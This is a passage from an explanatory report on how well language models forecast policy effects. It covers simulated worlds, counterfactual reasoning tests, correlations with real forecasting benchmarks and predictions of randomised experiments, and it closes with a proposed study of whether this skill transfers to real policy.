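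Models did better on common events. For events with probabilities between 5% and 95%, the best model in Micropolis was typically off by about 21 percentage points, and the best in Freeciv by 32. A Micropolis city without a mayor changes slowly and mostly continues its past trends, while the five rival civilizations in Freeciv can disrupt each other's plans.

### Inferring a hidden condition

None of these questions asked what would have happened in a run the model had already read to the end. To answer such a question, an advisor has to infer the run's hidden conditions from its outcome. Vashishtha and colleagues tested this step on its own in October 2025, using short computer programs.

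One of their example programs draws a hidden whole number from 2 to 8 and then takes an input. If the input is 15 or less, the output is the hidden number minus the input. If the input is larger, the program adds the two numbers when the hidden number is below 5 and multiplies them otherwise. Suppose the input was 10 and the output was −7. What would the output have been if the input had been 20?

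Because 3 − 10 = −7, the hidden number must be 3, so the answer is 23. Someone who skips this inference and imagines a fresh run has seven possible answers, from 22 to 160. In the interventional version, the researchers revealed that the hidden number was 3. Everything else stayed the same, so any difference in accuracy comes from having to infer the number.

Leading models of the time, such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, were 25% to 40% less accurate on the counterfactual version than on the interventional one. In many of the counterfactual programs, more than one hidden value fitted the output, so the model had to give every possible answer.

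| | Simple conditions | Longer conditions | Three hidden numbers | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76% | 90% | 42% | 74% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 61% | 59% | 59% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 33% | 42% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20% | 33% | 37% | 9% |

The column with three hidden numbers is probably closest to policy, where outcomes usually depend on several unknown conditions at once. In that column, o4-mini, otherwise the best of the four models, did worst.

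Vashishtha and colleagues read the models' reasoning to find out what went wrong. Some models tried every possible hidden value one by one. Others split the problem into pointless cases, or gave up and assumed a value. One model wrote that it would assume the hidden number was 3 because the problem was otherwise too complex. A policy advisor could similarly assume that a disease spreads mainly in schools instead of inferring this from the course of the epidemic.

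Larger models in the same family calculated more accurately, but they didn't always follow the right steps more closely. On three of the four kinds of program, a model with 7 billion parameters followed the steps more closely than one with 32 billion. Another language model, o4-mini, graded the steps, so these ratings are less reliable than the accuracy figures.

How much training helped depended on the method. Small models trained to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions improved on similar programs, but mostly not on loops or word problems. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers, worked better. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 14% to 68% on simple conditions and from 18% to 36% with three hidden numbers. The model also improved on the word problems, although it had practised only on programs. Its remaining errors were mainly in calculation.

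All the models in this test are now more than a year old, and newer ones are far better at mathematics and programming, so the gap may have shrunk or closed for problems this small. The programs were also much easier than a real inquiry in one respect, because the model could read the code, which showed exactly how the hidden number affected the output. Someone investigating an epidemic has to infer both the hidden conditions and how they affect the outcome.

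### What an advisor's answer is worth so far

The evidence is strongest that models can judge the direction of an effect. They usually moved their Freeciv forecasts the right way after news that mattered, and nearly all of them made good use of the vaccine in Starsim. Neither test shows whether a model can tell when a policy will have no effect, which a minister also needs to know. The Freeciv figure covers only news that made a real difference, and every vaccine in Starsim worked. A model that expects every policy to have an effect would do well on both tests, and the models' large moves after unimportant news suggest that some of them have this tendency.

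The best models estimated the size of a policy's effect well in an epidemic with stated rules, where they could have calculated the answer. The other models were often far off, and no model was reliable in Freeciv. For now, it would be sensible to ask a language model which policies are likely to help, and to get the size of the effect from an epidemic model or another explicit calculation. The language model could write and run that calculation itself, but these studies didn't test how well it would do this.

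The largest gap in the evidence is on hidden conditions, which have been tested directly only in small programs. A test involving a policy would take little more work, because Lee and colleagues ran all four of their vaccination arms under the same seeds, and Starsim matches random events between arms. An evaluator could choose one unvaccinated run, show a model how it ended, and ask how many people would have caught the disease in that same run if half the population had been vaccinated. The vaccinated run with the same seed gives the answer. Smaller outbreaks than those in the study would work best, because chance changed the study's totals so little that seeing the ending would hardly help. When an outbreak begins with three or four cases, chance determines whether it spreads at all, so a model that learns from the ending should clearly beat one that doesn't.

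## Whether scores carry over to real policy

A minister who hears that an advisor did well in simulated worlds will want to know what this implies about the real one. There are three possible claims, from the most modest to the boldest:

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking of advisors carries over | An advisor who beats another in simulators will usually beat it on real policies | Scores for the same advisors in simulators and on real policies whose effects we know |
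| Their typical errors carry over | An advisor who overstates effects by half in simulators will overstate real ones by about half | The same error, measured the same way in both places, and proof that correcting for it improves real predictions |
| A particular piece of advice is right because its author scored well | This advisor has a good score, so closing the schools next week will work | Evidence about these schools and this disease |

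A ranking can carry over even if the size of the errors doesn't. Suppose advisor G's predicted effects are wrong by 2 percentage points on average in simulators and by 10 in reality, while advisor H's are wrong by 4 and 20. G is better in both places, but a minister who expects G to be right to within 2 points will be badly misled. And an advisor that correctly predicts the direction of 80% of policies' effects, in simulators and in reality, is still wrong about one policy in five, and nobody can tell from the score which ones.

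### Rankings and general capability

Most of the evidence on rankings comes from the November 2026 study, in which Lee and colleagues combined each model's results on nine sets of questions into one score. They compared this score with results from three tests that use real events: FutureEval, a leaderboard run by the forecasting site Metaculus; Prophet Arena, which scores models on more than 1,300 events from the prediction market Kalshi; and ForecastBench, which keeps generating new questions about the world. They also compared it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many public benchmarks into one measure of general capability. The score's rank correlation with that index was 0.86.

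| Real-world test | Models | Correlation with simulator score | Correlation with capability index | Simulator score, adjusted for capability (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureEval | 18 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.59 (−0.04 to 0.88) |
| Prophet Arena | 9 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.67 (−0.47 to 1.00) |
| ForecastBench | 17 | 0.37 | 0.62 | −0.25 (−0.70 to 0.49) |

The first two correlations with the simulator score are high, but models could produce them without any skill at causal reasoning. Suppose the simulators and FutureEval both reward general abilities, such as reading long documents and doing arithmetic, and have nothing else in common. If one correlates 0.86 with general capability and the other 0.89, they will correlate about 0.86 × 0.89 = 0.77 with each other. The actual correlation was 0.90, so they may have something in common beyond general capability.

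To find out, Lee and colleagues removed the part of both rankings that capability predicts and correlated what was left. The last column of the table gives the results. The remaining correlation of 0.59 for FutureEval would be substantial if it were real, but all three intervals include zero. The negative figure for ForecastBench is puzzling. Six of the eight most capable models had no ForecastBench score, but these gaps don't fully explain it, because among the 14 models that both benchmarks cover, the simulator score still correlated 0.85 with FutureEval and only 0.46 with ForecastBench.

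The vaccination questions in Starsim are the closest of the nine sets to policy advice. Across 17 models, scores on them correlated 0.45 with ForecastBench scores, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.88. General capability could account for nearly all of this correlation. It correlated 0.67 with the vaccination scores and 0.62 with ForecastBench scores, so if it were the only link between the two, they would correlate at about 0.42 (0.67 × 0.62).

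Models' scores in the three simulators have little in common beyond capability. Overall scores in Freeciv, a strategy game, and Starsim, which simulates epidemics, had a correlation of 0.68, which fell to 0.14 after adjusting for capability. If no specific skill clearly carries over between these two simulators, it would be optimistic to assume that one carries over from either to real policy work.

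The June pilot points the same way. Lee and colleagues correlated about 30 models' Freeciv scores with the capability index and with ForecastBench, separately for each turn they had to forecast:

| Turn | 60 | 90 | 120 | 150 | 180 | 210 | 240 | 270 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| ForecastBench | – | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

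The two rows rise and fall together, as they would if capability explained both. The turn 60 questions required no forecasting, because the answers were in the report, yet scores on them correlated with capability about as strongly as scores on the turn 270 forecasts did. The best sign of a link beyond capability is at turn 90. Scores there correlated 0.63 with capability, and ForecastBench correlated 0.68 with capability, so capability alone would produce a correlation of about 0.63 × 0.68 = 0.43 between turn 90 scores and ForecastBench. The actual correlation between them was also 0.63.

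A minister might reasonably care only whether a ranking carries over, not why. For that purpose, the capability index is already almost as good as the simulator score at ranking models on FutureEval (0.89 against 0.90), and it is free. The adjustment for capability may be too strict. If judging causes is part of what makes a model capable, the adjustment removes some of the skill we want to measure.

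A more basic problem is that none of these real-world tests scores counterfactuals. Each question has only the outcome that followed from what people actually did. As the examples of levels and effects showed, an advisor can forecast outcomes well and still misjudge what a policy changes. Even a perfect correlation with FutureEval would therefore show only that simulators identify good forecasters, not that they identify good judges of policy. The simulator scores have the same gap, because even the vaccination scores measure levels rather than effects.

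### An error that recurs in measles records

The best evidence that an error can carry over comes from old measles epidemics. In Freeciv, the models' upper estimates were too low, with more than half of outcomes above the 75th percentile instead of at most a quarter. Lee and colleagues looked for the same error in weekly counts of reported measles cases in US states. They used 1,339 outbreak seasons that began between 1928 and 1962, before there was a vaccine. In the main test, 28 models saw the numbers without any label and forecast up to 20 weeks ahead:

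| Weeks ahead | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes above the 75th percentile | 60% | 69% | 81% | 85% | 85% | 82% |

At 20 weeks, all 28 models had rates above 25%. Telling the models that the numbers were measles cases didn't help. In a smaller matched comparison, the rate was 86% without the label and 92% with it.

Part of this error may come from how the researchers chose the outbreaks. They kept only those that were large enough, and used data from the complete season to start each forecast before the peak. A forecaster who doesn't know this will seem to expect too little growth. For instance, if the researchers kept only the larger half of all outcomes, 50% of those would exceed even a perfect 75th percentile. To raise that rate to 82%, they would have to discard about the smallest 70% of outcomes. That seems like a lot, so the models probably did underestimate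 growth, though by less than the table suggests.

The researchers also found the pattern by exploring the data, so it needs a fresh test. They had first suspected that the models' lower estimates were too high, which turned out not to be true overall, and noticed the pattern in the upper estimates during broader checks. Lee and colleagues say they have shown a shared error but not a shared mechanism. In Freeciv, the models may not have known how fast civilizations grow after turn 60, while with measles they may have misjudged how an epidemic accelerates.

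*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), an earlier analysis of Freeciv and measles forecasts, found that more capable models detected growth better and raised their upper estimates accordingly. This helped when the outcome was extreme but made them less accurate in the more common cases where it stayed near the middle. On scores that covered the whole range of outcomes, the more capable models could do worse. This is a further reason for caution, because the choice of outbreaks and score can change which models look best and whether their estimates look too high or too low.

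If the error is real, it matters for policy advice, because an advisor who underestimates an epidemic will usually undervalue a policy that would halve it. The measles records contain only one version of each epidemic, so they can't show whether models undervalue policies in this way.

### Predicting the results of real experiments

Randomised experiments come closest to supplying the missing comparison. They measure the average effect of a policy on real people, so an evaluator can ask an advisor to predict the effect before the results come out and then score the prediction. Evaluators can use them to test an advisor's answers to interventional questions but not unit-level ones.

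Early studies were promising but not conclusive. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, used an automated system to predict the outcomes of 276 experiments from the economics literature and got 78% right. The experiments came from well-known publications, so their results may have been in the models' training data. The system was less accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

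Hewitt and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 was remembering published results by looking separately at studies still unpublished when its training data ended. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.90 for those studies and 0.85 overall, so memory doesn't seem to explain the result. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, the final version published in *Nature*, covered 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants and reported that the predictions systematically overestimated the size of effects. In 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, the correlations were lower, though about as high as those of pooled expert forecasts. Most of this evidence is about how people answer survey questions after reading something, whereas a minister usually wants to change what people do.

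The strongest evidence so far is from November 2026. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six language models the plans that economists had registered before their studies and asked for the size of each effect. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all of them randomised trials. These are some of the results for the 21 papers that came out from May 2026 onwards:

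| Forecast | Mean squared error | After removing sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.0148 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| No effect | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |

The last column works like an excess score. A trial's reported effect differs from the true effect by chance, which on average adds the square of the trial's standard error to any forecaster's loss. Vivalt subtracted that amount wherever a standard error was available. On this measure, GPT-6 Astra's loss was 38% of the loss from always predicting no effect and 45% of the loss from predicting the average effect in the other papers.

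Vivalt measured the effects in standard deviations of the outcome. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations and its average error was 0.098. If the outcome is something that half of people do, such as getting vaccinated, these errors equal about 2.7 and 4.9 percentage points. That is accurate enough to find policies with large effects, but many useful policies change behaviour by less than 5 percentage points.

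The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Each model gave ranges that should have contained the reported effect 80% of the time. The ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time for five of the six models, and 65% of the time for GPT-5.1. Errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider, so a minister could use a range's width to decide whether to run a trial before acting.

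Vivalt took several precautions against models remembering the answers:

- Each model forecast only papers that came out after its reported training cutoff, and had no access to the internet.
- Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts, CVs and news stories, and excluded any paper whose results had already appeared.
- The models had to report any result they recalled. They reported none for the papers in the sample, but did recall some from papers that Vivalt had excluded, which suggests that the check works.
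- Removing up to half of the papers, starting with those a model had forecast best, still left the model more accurate than the average effect in the remaining papers.

These are good checks, and memory is unlikely to explain the result. The small sample is a bigger limitation, because it has only 21 papers and a few with very large errors dominate the averages. The models helped write 14,103 questions from the plans, but most had no clear match in the published papers. The studies also had unusually detailed plans, and longer plans tended to go with better forecasts, so a minister's half-page proposal would probably be harder to judge.

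### Why one experiment can't settle it

A study of two vaccination campaigns seems to point the other way. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, had GPT-4o and four smaller open-weight models predict whether each participant in trials in Sweden and rural Ghana would get a COVID-19 vaccine. They then compared the simulated people who received a treatment with those who did not. One treatment in Sweden was a payment of 200 kronor, which raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants whose results the researchers had held back:

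| Source of the estimate | Effect of the payment |
|---|---|
| Held-back participants | +4.7 points |
| Four models trained on related studies | +45, +20, +8 and −5 points |
| Four models trained on a fifth of the trial | +1.6 to +2.8 points |
| That fifth of the trial itself | +1.6 points |
| GPT-4o without extra training | +4.2 points |

Training on a fifth of the trial made the models' predicted vaccination rates look realistic, but their estimated effects mostly copied that small sample, including its chance errors. The models again matched levels better than effects, and scores for individual predictions barely reflect this difference. Batistoni and colleagues calculate that a 5-point treatment effect changes the Brier score for such predictions by only about 0.002.

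GPT-4o's answer may be less impressive than it looks, because the model could have memorised it. The published result for the whole trial was also 4.2 points, and GPT-4o's training ended after publication. But exposure to a trial doesn't guarantee a right answer. The public training data of another model, OLMo 2, contain the Swedish trial, and that model still failed to reproduce the trial's results.

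The study is weaker evidence against current models than it may seem. Its models were old or small, and they simulated participants one at a time, whereas Vivalt's models forecast the effect directly. The trials were also too noisy to reveal much about the models' accuracy. Across the five Swedish treatments, the typical error was 2.3 to 3.0 points for the models trained only on part of the trial and 2.3 points for a forecast of no effect. Chance variation among the held-back participants could alone produce an error of up to 3.5 points, so even a model that predicted the true effects exactly could have scored no better than a forecast of no effect.

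An advisor's good score does not establish that any single piece of its advice is right. Nearly 5,000 people took part in the held-back portion of the Swedish trial, yet the plausible range for the payment's effect still ran from about 1 point to 8. Predictions of 2 points and 7 points would both fit that result. Only an average over many experiments can separate good advisors from bad ones, and that average can hide poor performance on some policies. A system that is right 78% of the time could be right 90% of the time on three-quarters of policies and 42% of the time, worse than a coin toss, on the rest.

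### Whether forecasting skill generalises

Simulator scores are useful to a ministry only if skill in one setting carries over to another. Don Moore, a psychologist at Berkeley who worked on the Good Judgment Project but not on FOCUS, doubts that it does. He told Quartz that people in his research who overcame overconfidence in one area did not necessarily do so in another, and that forecasting skill might be similar.

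In FOCUS, a team of people chosen for their record of predicting world events also came first when the questions were about simulated worlds. This counts against Moore, because predicting elections has little in common with predicting a simulated epidemic. But it is evidence that skill carries over from reality to simulators, and a ministry needs evidence that it carries over from simulators to reality. The direction wouldn't matter much if FOCUS had measured a correlation across many individuals. It compared whole teams instead, so part of the winning team's lead may have come from something other than a transferable skill.

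Quartz also describes a real test from the spring of 2020, when forecasters on Good Judgment's public platform made more accurate predictions about COVID-19 than infectious disease experts in five of six weeks. The figures came from the head of the company that sells the superforecasters' predictions, and the forecasters were predicting what would happen rather than what a policy would change.

Studies of social scientists support both sides. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023), teams predicted twelve trends, such as life satisfaction and political polarisation, during the first year of the pandemic. On average they did no better than simple statistical rules. Only one of the top teams was among the winners of a second tournament six months later. Moore would expect that, though picking winners from short contests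 exaggerates the role of luck.

Accuracy in forecasting experiments looks more stable. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 100 projects on a website where researchers collect predictions before they publish their results. People who were accurate about one study tended to be accurate about others, and a small group did consistently well. Expertise in the field didn't help, and more confident people were less accurate. This is the best evidence that skill at predicting effects is a lasting trait, but all the projects were in social science, so it only shows that the skill transfers between similar tasks.

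### A study that would measure transfer

Nobody appears to have compared the same advisors' effect scores in simulators with their errors on real experiments. The November study and Vivalt's have at most two models in common, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable, which is far too few to correlate anything. A proper study could work like this:

1. Recruit a large group of people, and models from as many laboratories as possible.
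2. Give them all the same simulated worlds, with unfamiliar rules, and ask for the outcome with and without a policy. Score the difference between the two answers.
3. Give them the plans of at least 40 randomised policy experiments whose results nobody has published. The experimenters keep the results sealed until every forecast is in.
4. Score those forecasts against the reported effects and subtract the sampling error, as Vivalt did.
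5. Measure general capability, with a benchmark index for the models and tests of numeracy and reasoning for the people.
6. Check whether the simulator scores predict the real scores after adjusting for capability.

It would also be worth asking the advisors ordinary forecasting questions about real events. If their accuracy on those questions predicts their accuracy on the experiments as well as their simulator scores do, a ministry doesn't need a simulator to choose its advisors.

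The difficulty is finding enough advisors. The number needed to detect a correlation r, with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% significance level, is about

((1.96 + 0.84)/z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

For a correlation of 0.45, like the one between the vaccination scores and ForecastBench, z is 0.485 and the answer is 37 advisors. Adjusting for capability adds only one to this number. But it may leave a much smaller correlation to detect:

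| Correlation left after adjusting for capability | Advisors needed |
|---|---|
| 0.59 | 22 |
| 0.45 | 38 |
| 0.30 | 86 |
| 0.20 | 195 |

These advisors must be independent, and models from the same laboratory are not. They often share training data and methods, and a small model may have learned from a larger one. The 24 models in the November study came from seven laboratories, and ten of them were from OpenAI. If any two models from the same laboratory had a correlation of 0.7 on both the simulator test and the real one, the 24 models would provide about as much information as seven independent advisors. There may not be 38 independent laboratories, so we can't settle the question by studying models alone. This is the reason to recruit people, who are much easier to find in large numbers. DellaVigna and Vivalt, for example, had 53,298 forecasts.

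Better measurement also reduces the number of advisors needed. Suppose the true correlation between the two skills is 0.6, but both tests are so short that scores on either one would have a correlation of only 0.75 with scores on a retest using new questions. The study would then find a correlation of only about 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. With perfect measurement, 20 advisors would be enough instead of 37. Adding worlds and experiments can therefore partly substitute for adding advisors.

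The same data could show whether an advisor's typical errors in the simulators carry over to real policy. If an advisor overstates simulated effects by half, the evaluator divides its predictions of real effects by 1.5 and checks whether they improve. Most forecasters overestimate real effects, however, so shrinking almost anyone's predictions would help. A fair test therefore compares these individual corrections with shrinking every advisor's predictions by the same amount. If the individual corrections do better, the simulator results contain useful information about each advisor's own errors.

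The study should also compare the best-scoring advisor with the average of all the forecasts. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, 208 academics predicted the effects of 15 treatments. Their average forecast correlated at 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasters. Even if rankings carry over perfectly, a minister might do better to average the forecasts of ten decent advisors than to find the one with the highest score.

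### What breaks the link

Simulated and real policy differ in several ways that could change which advisor is best.

Real people adapt to policy, as the Lucas critique warns, but rule-based game opponents and the simulated people in simple epidemic models don't. Even experiments miss some of this adaptation. A single payment might raise vaccination by 5 percentage points, but if the government paid every year, some people might put off a vaccine they would otherwise have had at once until the money was offered. An advisor that considers such reactions gets no credit for it in a simulated world where nobody reacts. An advisor can also be wrong about how people behave now. In the study by Batistoni and colleagues, three of the four open-weight models, before any extra training, predicted that vaccination would rise steeply with income and education, but it hardly rose with either.

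A simulator may leave out mechanisms that matter in the real world, and it can match past data for the wrong reasons, as the two models of the town with the school outbreak did. In Ghana, whether someone got vaccinated depended heavily on their village, and participants' age, education and income did not show which villages had higher uptake. The cause might have been a trusted nurse or a bad road to the clinic. If the simulator doesn't include nurses, an advisor's score can't reflect that it would have asked about them.

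Goals in a simulator are defined precisely, for example as the number of new infections by day 60. A minister may just want to "protect the vulnerable without wrecking the economy", and part of the advisor's job is to work out what that means. The choice of goal can matter as much as the forecast. Vivalt ranked the effects in two ways, by the model's average estimate and by its 90th percentile, which favours options with a small chance of a very good result. Depending on the model, 21% to 40% of the top tenth differed between the two rankings. Two ministers with the same forecasts, one cautious and one hoping for a breakthrough, should often choose different policies. An advisor who never asks what the minister wants could give bad advice even if the forecasts are accurate.

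The numbers in a world report are correct, up to date and all in one place, unlike most real evidence. In a real epidemic, case counts arrive late and omit people who never took a test. If infections double every week and the figures are a week old, the minister sees at most half the current number. An advisor that is excellent at calculating from clean numbers may be poor at noticing that the numbers are wrong. An evaluator can easily test for this by delaying some figures in the report, deleting others and adding a confident but mistaken memo from an official, then asking the same questions about the same world. If the advisors' ranking changes, the original scores are a poor guide to which advisor would do best in a ministry.
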